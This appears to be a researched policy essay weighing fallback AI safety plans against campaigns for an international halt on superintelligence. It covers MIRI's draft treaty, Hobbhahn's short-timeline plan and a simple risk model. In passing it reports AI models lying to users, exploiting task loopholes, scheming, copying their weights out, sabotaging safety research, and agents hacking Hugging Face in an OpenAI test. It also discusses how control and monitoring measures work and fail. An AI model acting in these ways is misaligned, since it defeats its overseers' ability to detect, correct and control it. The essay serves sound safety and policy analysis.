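# Do fallback AI safety plans help or hinder campaigns for an international halt?

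## What halt campaigns ask for and what fallback plans assume

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Many of the leading AI companies have said that they intend to build it. Some people who think this is dangerous campaign for an international agreement to stop the work. Others write fallback plans for reducing the danger if there is no agreement and the companies keep racing one another. The two groups share most of their fears, and some people belong to both, but they disagree over whether writing fallback plans hinders the campaign for a halt.

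### Why a race might end in catastrophe

The central fear is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) summarize the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of takeover.

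Their argument begins with how developers make modern AI. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and no one can read from them why a model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Training nevertheless produces systems that pursue goals over longer and longer tasks. Developers already fail at what should be the easier part of the problem. Users talk models out of their restrictions, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts. If AI systems then take over AI research itself, they could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. The hardest problems would first appear at a level of capability where humanity could not recover from a mistake. Competition increases the danger, because a developer who stops alone just gives the lead to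 another. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained xAI's part in the race by the belief that it would happen anyway.

People who accept this outline disagree widely about how likely it is. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues also collect lower estimates: 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything, and most gave less. None of these figures is a measurement. Misbehaviour by present models is well documented, but the claim that it could lead to takeover is an inference about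 systems that nobody has built yet.

The spread of risk estimates matters more here than the average. Someone who expects almost any race to end in extinction will think a fallback plan could save little, while someone who puts the risk at 20% may think good preparation could halve it. MIRI researchers argue that even a 10% risk is far more than any other industry would be allowed to impose, and that this alone justifies stopping.

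### Halt, slowdown and fallback

A halt is an enforced international stop to work towards superintelligence until that work can be done safely. A coordinated slowdown is an agreement between states that lets AI development continue at a capped and verified pace. A fallback plan is meant to lower the risk of catastrophe if states agree on neither. One example is Marius Hobbhahn's plan for what to do if very capable AI arrives within a few years. *AI 2040* is a tiered plan, which ranks several courses of action by how much political will each needs.

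Real proposals do not always fit their labels. For example, a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, could slow development or form part of a halt, depending on its terms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. If that trend continued under a fixed cap that left research free, after five years a developer could achieve with the same compute what would have taken about 240 times as much at the start, so the cap would slow development without stopping it. The same cap could form part of a halt if it had no end date and came with a ban on research into better methods. A cap that one country imposes on its own companies is neither a halt nor a coordinated slowdown.

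A one-year pause falls short of a halt even if every state joins, because it ends after a year whether or not anyone has learned to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research treats a short pause as a way to gain time for setting up a long moratorium, so much would depend on what negotiators did during the year. A pause by the United States alone would be weaker still. The MIRI authors estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, in which case a year-long pause would last about twice as long as the American lead.

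The third case, a company's own safety policy, is easier to classify. The company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards or stop when it finds them, but the policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it. This makes it a fallback measure, even if it contains the word "pause".

Fallback plans assume that an agreement may not come in time. The MIRI authors hardly disagree, writing that their proposal "is not going to be implemented tomorrow". The plans also assume that somebody will carry them out, which usually means a developer using part of its lead time (the time before a rival catches up) to work on safety instead of getting further ahead. Finally, they assume that partial measures will make a real difference. Many plans count on early advanced systems to do much of the safety research while humans keep them in check.

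Scher and colleagues dispute this last assumption. They argue that the first such systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it are dangerous to create. They add that the early systems may be neither trustworthy nor controllable. They grant that the approach might work if developers became far more cautious than they are today, but they say that nobody should be confident in it and that it is an irresponsible gamble with stakes this high.

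If a halt is not yet politically feasible, MIRI's second choice is for governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal machinery for monitoring AI development and shutting it down. States could build this machinery before they agree that they need it. The proposal differs from a fallback plan because every part of it would also serve a halt.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Most demands for a halt are a sentence or two long, but the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has fifteen articles and a commentary that draws mainly on arms control.

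The United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. The authors expect nearly all other states to join over time, with sanctions on some states that hold out. For Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, they suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

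The ban's main rule is that no one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Some developers had already exceeded this limit by then; the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. Companies may keep running their existing models but may not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. For new training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission, and the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Because better methods would soon make any such limit ineffective, the draft also restricts work on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper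 to train.

Enforcing these limits depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member has to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. The threshold of 16 comes partly from the training limits, since a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Each member then has to update its register at least every 90 days, and inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors also verify whether chips in the declared facilities are training new models or only running old ones, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work.

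The authors think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The draft therefore forbids much that a foreign government could not detect unaided, so detection would also have to rely on domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers.

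A member that suspects a breach notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then order an inspection, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members may take these actions against non-members too, and other members undertake not to retaliate. One weakness is that an inspection needs consensus on the Council, so at the start neither the United States nor China could face one without its own consent. For those two countries, the draft relies on each side's spies, asylum for whistleblowers and, in the end, the threat of force.

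The agreement has no expiry date. The conditions for lifting it remain open to negotiation, but the authors suggest a safety field with a years-long record of solving safety problems, expert consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. A state may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters during that time. It may still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

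In 2025 the authors judged this design technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but said the political will did not exist. They also expected the design to become less effective over time, because it mostly covers the training of new models. Once existing models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to police what people do with those models, which is harder and more invasive.

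MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses wartime alliances to explain why rivals would sign such an agreement, citing the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The essay concedes that the threat from superintelligence is not yet as clear as the enemy those allies faced, but expresses hope that it will become so in time. The draft agreement therefore depends on leaders coming to believe in the danger, and it is the campaigns' job to persuade them.

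### The campaigns

The broadest appeal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The AI Safety Newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015.

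Because the Statement is short and names no treaty, threshold or enforcer, people who agree on little else can sign it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2026 conference version of the MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents the draft agreement as an example of what the prohibition could look like in practice. Still, signing the Statement does not mean endorsing air strikes on data centres. The Statement's second condition also goes beyond safety, because even a superintelligence that every expert thought harmless would need the public's approval.

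ControlAI, an advocacy group that mainly tries to persuade legislators, wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI everywhere. It defines such AI by power rather than skill, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". In August 2026 its *Superintelligent AI* campaign page listed more than 125 supporters among British lawmakers and more than 30 among Canadian ones. The page also said ControlAI had briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. The endorsements do not commit any government. Andrea Miotti, who leads the group, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

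PauseAI is a volunteer movement, best known for street protests, that wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) along with ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Other backers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

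Other popular campaigns ask for something different. Online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers promote Team Human's *#TeamHuman* pledge, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would create a cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until safety standards are in place. A second Resistbot petition, *No More Blank Checks for AI*, adds that the bill would prohibit systems that exceed human capabilities or that humans cannot control. The ban would be national, so foreign developers could continue unless other countries took matching action.

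### Where governments stood in late 2026

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre (2026) describes the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer. The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. "Pacing" is closer to a coordinated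 slowdown than a halt, and a declaration on human control is compatible with a slowdown, a halt or neither.

President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI and promised instead that the Department of Justice would keep watch (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The same report notes that several American AI industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, so some of them were by then more open to an agreement than the president was.

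Halt campaigners also ask for measures short of a halt when they think they can get them. The Future of Life Institute's requests that month were narrower than its Statement. Aguirre asked every country for licensing, liability for companies and their executives, exclusion of unsafe firms from national markets, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, repeated that last demand in reply to a joint statement by heads of state. A single government could begin on most of these measures without a treaty.

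In November Trump and Xi Jinping both spoke at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump called AI "almost completely good" except for some "bad elements" that need careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", but the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules might still accept strict domestic ones, or a bargain with China alone. The administration also habitually calls all AI "super intelligence", so when Trump refuses to let anyone "stifle SI", the refusal covers ordinary chatbots as well as the systems that campaigners want to prohibit.

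Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and called for cooperation on safety. His call came days after Washington moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. It is an opening for talks, but well short of an offer to halt. The MIRI draft cannot start without both the US and China, and the US was rejecting international rules.

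### The dispute in two forms

People who write fallback plans can take this situation as evidence that the world may well need one, while halt campaigners can take it as evidence that they still have a lot of persuading to do and can't lose much of the support they have.

Critics of fallback plans make two charges, and evidence for one is of little help in judging the other. The first is that the plans divert resources from campaigns for a halt. Researchers, organisers and donors have limited time and money, and what they spend preparing for a race they cannot also spend preventing it. The campaigns lose only what they would otherwise have received, so an engineer who would never have lobbied a legislator takes nothing from them by working on safeguards. The second charge is that the plans weaken the political case for a halt. A published plan for getting through the race may lead ministers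 and voters to think the race is survivable, which would give them a reason not to stop it. Even a plan written in someone's spare time could have this effect, while a large technical programme that no politician has heard of could absorb many people without changing public opinion.

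## The case for fallback plans as insurance

The usual defence of fallback plans has three premises: a halt may not happen, preparing for that outcome will lower the risk of catastrophe, and the preparation does little harm to the campaign for a halt. Anyone who accepts all three should want the work to go ahead, even if they would much prefer a halt.

Hardly anyone disputes that a halt may not come. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst said at the same hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China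 pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this because he could not see the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, letting AI agents operate unchecked.

It would take much more to show that a halt will not come. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarizes a game-theory model of two racing firms, neither of which knows whether the other would ever stop. If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, the race always ends in finite time, though each would prefer to stop second. The firms in the model are idealized, but the result suggests that the length of a race depends partly on verification, which governments can build.

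### Hobbhahn's plan for a race

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, where a model knowingly deceives people while it pursues other goals. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagined an AI company that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and promised to follow his plan if it delayed the company by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready for such a company. He called the post "low-effort" and hoped other people would write better plans, perhaps for a prize.

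He justified planning with a kind of insurance argument. His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, but he thought people with longer forecasts should still give this at least a 10% chance, which he considered enough to need a plan.

Hobbhahn made what he called the conservative assumption that "nobody is willing to stop racing". He also assumed no major scientific breakthroughs in safety, no change in the basic design of AI and no major international treaty. He hoped for good international governance but wanted a plan that would still be useful without it. Someone who thinks a halt quite likely could make the same assumption, because it describes the situation the plan is for.

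The plan has two minimum goals, and Hobbhahn expected a catastrophe by default unless developers met both. The first is that by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, its developer can protect the model's weights, and the ideas behind it, against all but the most determined efforts of the strongest states. Otherwise a thief could run the model without safeguards, or the model could copy itself out of the company. The second is that when an AI first speeds up safety research greatly, say tenfold, either it isn't scheming or its developer can detect the scheming or stop it from succeeding.

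Meeting both goals would not make superintelligence safe. In the scenario Hobbhahn had in mind, one or a few American projects, protected by the US government and military, keep their best model from the public and use it mostly for safety research. The model might do a century's worth of human research in less than a year, and the developers use the results to make the next system safe. The plan covers the period before this research begins, and what happens afterwards depends on the quality of the AI's research.

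Partial success is also less valuable than it sounds because developers need to meet both goals. If preparation gave each goal a hypothetical 60% chance, and the two were independent, developers would meet both only 36% of the time.

Hobbhahn sorted the measures into two layers. He considered everything in the first layer essential:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and true to what drives their behaviour
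- monitoring their reasoning and actions
- control, which means restrictions that prevent serious harm even if a model is scheming
- research on how scheming arises
- tests of whether the other measures work
- physical and computer security

The second layer contains better training methods, longer-term research, more openness about companies' safety reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first. Hobbhahn thought the culture he wanted existed only in militaries, if anywhere, and there was too little time to build it. As a substitute, he wanted each company's leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause and then look for it, so even his plan for a race includes conditions for stopping.

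Hobbhahn listed many of the plan's weaknesses himself. The plan adds safeguards without checking whether they would all fail for the same reason, and it does not state how much risk is acceptable. It may also be inconsistent. To keep models' reasoning readable, Hobbhahn wanted companies to accept up to double the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones, but a company that refuses to wait more than three months might refuse that too.

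Events since then have strengthened the case for having a plan but weakened this particular one. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) reports that when researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. His short timeline looks at least as plausible as it did when he wrote the plan.

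But readable reasoning, the first item in Hobbhahn's first layer, had already begun to disappear. Gallego asked him how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not follow. According to Liu, he answered "Minus 12 months". He said that researchers had no reliable technical solution, and that training other models to interpret the reasoning would be "very brittle". The 2025 plan provides for this case by making control the main defence and monitoring the backup, though this is not the defence Hobbhahn preferred.

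### Governments and the treaty window

Readers first objected that the plan left out governments. A commenter called Akash pointed out that it left nearly everything to the companies and to researchers who could influence them. The US government appears mainly as a guard. Akash wanted the plan to include work that would make the government more likely to step in, or to act sensibly if it did: demonstrating dangerous abilities, briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies and developing verification for an international deal. He accepted that the government might not react in time, but thought everyone should be very uncertain about this, given how suddenly it had acted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, more recently, against TikTok.

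Akash had pointed out that government action was missing, though not as a criticism, and Hobbhahn did not defend the omission. Hobbhahn answered that he would love to see somebody set out that part in more detail, and that writing it might show which governance work should come first. He treated it as a companion plan for someone else to write.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for its own treaty, also replied. Under the treaty it describes in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the United States, China and other signatories would make commitments that take effect once AI comes too close to loss of control. The Observatory argued that a sudden increase in government involvement would create an opportunity for such a treaty. With officials and the public alarmed, it said, the United States and China might agree within a few weeks to a year. It concluded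 that a plan for short timelines should include pushing for a treaty when that opportunity comes.

The first half of this prediction held up well after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders would bring senators of both parties together on 16 September to hear Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. Two weeks later Hobbhahn testified in the Senate, asking for independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and action to keep models' reasoning open to inspection. These requests came straight from his 2025 plan, but this time he was making them to a government. The attention came within about two months of the break-in. No treaty had followed by early October, though the year that the reply allowed for one had not yet passed.

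Other readers questioned how much the plan would reduce the risk even if a company followed it. One noted that the level of security Hobbhahn asked for would probably fail against a leading state that made theft a top priority. Another pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1's release, probably without stealing anything. On that evidence, a careful developer might have about nine weeks before a less careful one caught up. The plan does not explain how the careful developer's safety research would stop the less careful one.

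Hobbhahn wrote that a plan missing any one of the first-layer measures would very likely end in catastrophe. One commenter thought this too gloomy, replying that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first powerful research AI from scheming successfully, even without the other control measures. Hobbhahn conceded the point about his wording and said he meant that the risk would be clearly higher than humanity should accept, though it could be far below 100%.

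### A simple model

A little algebra shows how the three premises fit together. The model is an illustration, and none of its numbers are estimates.

Let h be the chance of a halt if nobody does fallback work, and c the risk of catastrophe under a halt. Let r₀ be the risk in a race without fallback work and r₁ the risk in a race with it. Finally, let d be the amount by which the work lowers the chance of a halt. Without the work, the total risk is

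hc + (1 − h)r₀

and with the work it is

(h − d)c + (1 − h + d)r₁.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the work lowers the total risk when

(1 − h)(r₀ − r₁) > d(r₁ − c).

The left side is the benefit when the race would have happened anyway. The right side is the harm when the fallback work prevents a halt. In the second case, the risk rises from c to r₁, not r₀, because the fallback work still reduces it.

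Suppose first that h is 0.10, c is 0.05, r₀ is 0.45 and r₁ is 0.30. The left side is 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.135, and r₁ − c is 0.25, so the break-even value of d is 0.54. With these numbers the work always helps, because it cannot lower the chance of a halt by more than 0.10. Even if it eliminated that chance, the total risk would fall from 0.41 to 0.30.

If h stays at 0.10 but c is 0.10, r₀ is 0.95 and r₁ is 0.94, the left side falls to 0.009, r₁ − c rises to 0.84, and the break-even value of d is about 0.011. A drop of just over one percentage point in the chance of a halt would then cancel the whole benefit of the fallback work. If the work lowered that chance by two points, total risk would rise from 0.865 to about 0.873.

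Fallback work lowers total risk, even if it destroys every chance of a halt, when the ratio (r₀ − r₁)/(r₀ − c) is greater than h, the chance of a halt. This ratio is the reduction in risk from fallback work divided by the reduction from a halt. In the optimistic example it is 15/40, or 37.5%, far above the 10% chance of a halt. In the pessimistic example it is 1/85, or about 1.2%.

The shortcut also shows that the insurance argument weakens as campaigns do better. If the chance of a halt in the optimistic example were 50%, a fraction of 37.5% would no longer be enough, and the work would do net harm if it lowered the chance of a halt by more than 30 percentage points. People who write fallback plans because a halt is unlikely should therefore take more care over the plans' political effects if a halt becomes likely.

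The reduction in risk, r₀ − r₁, matters much more than the level of risk. The table keeps h and c at 0.10 and r₀ at 0.60, and varies only the reduction.

| Risk in a race with fallback work (r₁) | Reduction (r₀ − r₁) | Largest drop in the chance of a halt that the work can cause without raising total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1 point | 1.8 points |
| 0.57 | 3 points | 5.7 points |
| 0.55 | 5 points | 10 points, the whole chance |
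| 0.45 | 15 points | no limit, because break-even exceeds the whole chance |

If fallback plans reduce the risk from a race by one point, lowering r₀ from 0.95 to 0.60 raises the break-even drop only from 1.1 points to 1.8. People who disagree widely about how dangerous a race is can therefore still agree about fallback plans, if they agree about how much the plans would help.

The work could also make a halt more likely, for example by producing test results that alarm politicians. Then d is negative and, as long as a race is more dangerous than a halt, the right side of the inequality is negative too, so the work helps even if it achieves nothing technically. This possibility matters most to pessimists, who expect little from safeguards and should therefore judge safety research mainly by its effect on politics. If the work raised the chance of a halt by one point, the reduction in risk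 would nearly double in the pessimistic example, from 0.9 points to about 1.7, but would hardly change in the optimistic one, from 13.5 points to 13.75.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the possibility of a coordinated slowdown. It treats c as fixed, although a halt might break down, and earlier fallback work could then save lives. And r₁ could be higher than r₀ if safety work helped companies build dangerous systems sooner, in which case fallback work would increase the risk instead of reducing it.

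### How much preparation can achieve

The sharpest public argument over r₀ − r₁ followed the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, wrote a short critical review. He thought the halt proposed in the book was extremely unlikely and might do harm if governments handled it badly, since stopping the leaders would let other developers catch up and join a later race. He also complained that the proposal distracted people from concrete technical and governance work, which reverses the charge that fallback plans crowd out campaigns for a halt.

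MacAskill later described trying to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The person equated AI safety with stopping AI, thought that would never happen and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that an earlier article by Yudkowsky was largely to blame. One remembered conversation cannot show how common this reaction is, but it shows that a halt campaign can harm fallback work too.

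In his reply, Rob Bensinger of MIRI took MacAskill to want governments to sit back while companies raced. MacAskill said this was wrong. He thought the option of slowing AI down later would be extremely valuable, supported government monitoring of computing power and considered the present situation crazy. He called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and had put it at 1 to 10% in a podcast. He argued that risks like these call for trying everything that helps a bit, including ways to slow AI down.

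So the two men agreed on much of what governments should do in the near term, but disagreed about what safety work could achieve in a race. MacAskill expected people to first make an AI somewhat below human level safe, then use it to help make a human-level AI safe, then use both to help with the next, and so on. He did not claim that today's techniques would work on a superintelligence. Developers could gain extra time along the way through control measures, or even by making deals with AI systems whose goals differed from their own. MacAskill also expected AI to improve quickly but not instantly. His best guess was that full automation of AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one, though he gave a 10 to 20% chance to something much faster.

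Bensinger expected the chain to fail near the start. When asked how much progress people and AIs below superhuman level could make on the problem during a race, he said basically none. He said researchers find patches for bad behaviour without understanding its causes. Like Scher and colleagues, he doubted that an AI could be both weak enough to trust and strong enough to do better. A weak system might report that it can't solve the problem, make no visible progress or mislead people with confident mistakes, and a stronger one might sabotage the work. MIRI considers present safety research relevant but far from sufficient.

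He illustrated the difficulty with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but testing the general's loyalty while a coup is impossible reveals little about what he will do once one could succeed. Slower growth gives people more time to run tests, but every test still happens before the general has a real opportunity. Bensinger compared slow growth to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

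This argument is strong against anyone who treats good behaviour by today's models as proof that later ones will be safe. It is weaker as a reason to set r₀ − r₁ close to zero. Evidence from weak systems can be unreliable and still have some value, and a developer might catch some dangerous systems before they had a chance to take over. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that no work done now, even with help from advanced AI, would make a difference. One reader responded by asking how anyone could be confident that such work would be enough, and said it was unlikely to bring the risk of takeover below 50%. The insurance argument doesn't depend on either kind of confidence, because cutting the risk from 95% to 80% would be a very good reason to do the work even though the remaining risk would be appallingly high.

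Hobbhahn and MIRI also disagree about how much useful safety research AI could do in a few months. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI objected that plans to race ahead of China leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. Hobbhahn's imaginary company offered a similar three months, but he hoped AI would do decades of research in that time, while MIRI expects it to do little that anyone can trust.

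The book's thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, covers only superintelligence built on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". So even Yudkowsky and Soares could in principle accept a large r₀ − r₁ if they thought the necessary understanding could arrive during a race.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had made a more hopeful case in 2023. He preferred the term "playbook" to "plan". In his view, people need a plan when they will fail by default and several unlikely things must all go right, while a playbook suits cases where the outcome is uncertain and each of several moves improves the odds, even if the others go badly. Karnofsky thought AI risk called for a playbook. He saw a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing, though he didn't think the chance was good enough to relax.

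His four moves were research on making AI safe, standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He argued that even partial success with any of them would help a little. For example, if a foreign power took several months longer to steal a model, the careful developer would have those months for safety research. On this view, r₀ − r₁ is a sum of modest gains, whereas Hobbhahn's two goals must both be met.

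Karnofsky considered the careful company the riskiest move, because an AI company can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders can hardly tell whether its leaders will stay careful. He also disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president. His standards move overlaps with what halt campaigners want. It starts with voluntary rules that companies can easily get around, but if it goes very well, governments take over the rules and use sanctions or cyberattacks to enforce them abroad or to block AI development. In the model, that success could raise the chance of a halt as well as lower the risk in a race.

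MIRI's leaders had been far gloomier than Karnofsky. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke, writing that humanity was not going to solve the problem "or even try very hard". A person can be that pessimistic about r₀ and still think preparation is useful, or think the risk of a race is modest but impossible to reduce. In practice, though, pessimism about r₀ and doubt that preparation helps tend to go together. MacAskill remarked that he knew nobody who put the risk of ruin at 10% and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it.

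Nobody has measured either r₀ or r₁. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former insiders at AI companies warned a New York City Council hearing in October that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. The insiders' warning supports a small r₀ − r₁, but like MacAskill's optimism, it is a judgement about systems that do not exist yet.

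Someone unsure which side is right can average over the two, for example by giving a 20% chance to the model's optimistic numbers and an 80% chance to its pessimistic ones. On that weighting, fallback work reduces risk by an average of 3.4 percentage points before counting any harm to the campaign. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of a halt by about 4.7 points, nearly half of the 10% chance assumed in both cases. Even someone who mostly sides with MIRI should therefore support fallback work if it lowers the chance of a halt by a point or two, and oppose it if it lowers that chance by five or more.

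## Whether fallback work draws people and money away from halt campaigns

The criticism that fallback work diverts resources from halt campaigns has three premises: people and money for reducing AI risk are limited, fallback work takes most of them, and some would otherwise go to the campaigns. Budgets and staff numbers can show where most of the people and money go, but not where they would have gone without fallback work.

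### Funding and staff on each side

The fullest recent list of donors is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of eleven funders on the Effective Altruism Forum. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* gives a 2025 estimate of staff numbers. The figures for the three campaign groups come from the groups themselves.

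| Group | Size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven AI safety funders | About $550 million in 2025, $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | All AI safety grants, with some double counting |
| Coefficient Giving alone | $400 million in 2025, $1 billion expected in 2026 | For 2025, public grants from two of its funds |
| Technical safety staff | About 600 full-time equivalents in 2025 | Technical work across the field |
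| MIRI | About $7.1 million spent in 2025, $8 million forecast for 2026 | The whole organisation, including a little technical research |
| ControlAI | Fewer than 15 staff in 2025 | The whole organisation |
| PauseAI | Less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 | All its work in more than 15 countries, without the separate PauseAI US |

The funders' totals, which include policy work, training courses and some halt advocacy, are much larger than spending on fallback work. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Many entries are estimates. For example, the bulletin doubled Longview Philanthropy's half-year total to get its figure of $350 million for 2026.

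Estimates for technical research alone are less complete. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the funder's AI safety spending at about $50 million in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks, and says the funder offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. Part of the jump from $50 million to the bulletin's $400 million a year later probably comes from different counting methods, since one of the two funds behind the larger figure covers catastrophic risks in general. Single grants can still be very large compared with campaign budgets. Redwood Research, which develops control measures and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is over four times what MIRI expected to spend in 2026, although the grant may cover several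 years.

The staff estimate also includes about 500 non-technical workers, but most work on AI governance has aims other than a halt, so they should not all be counted as halt campaigners. Political money for AI safety should not all be counted as support for a halt either. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. The group campaigns for AI safeguards, which fall well short of a halt.

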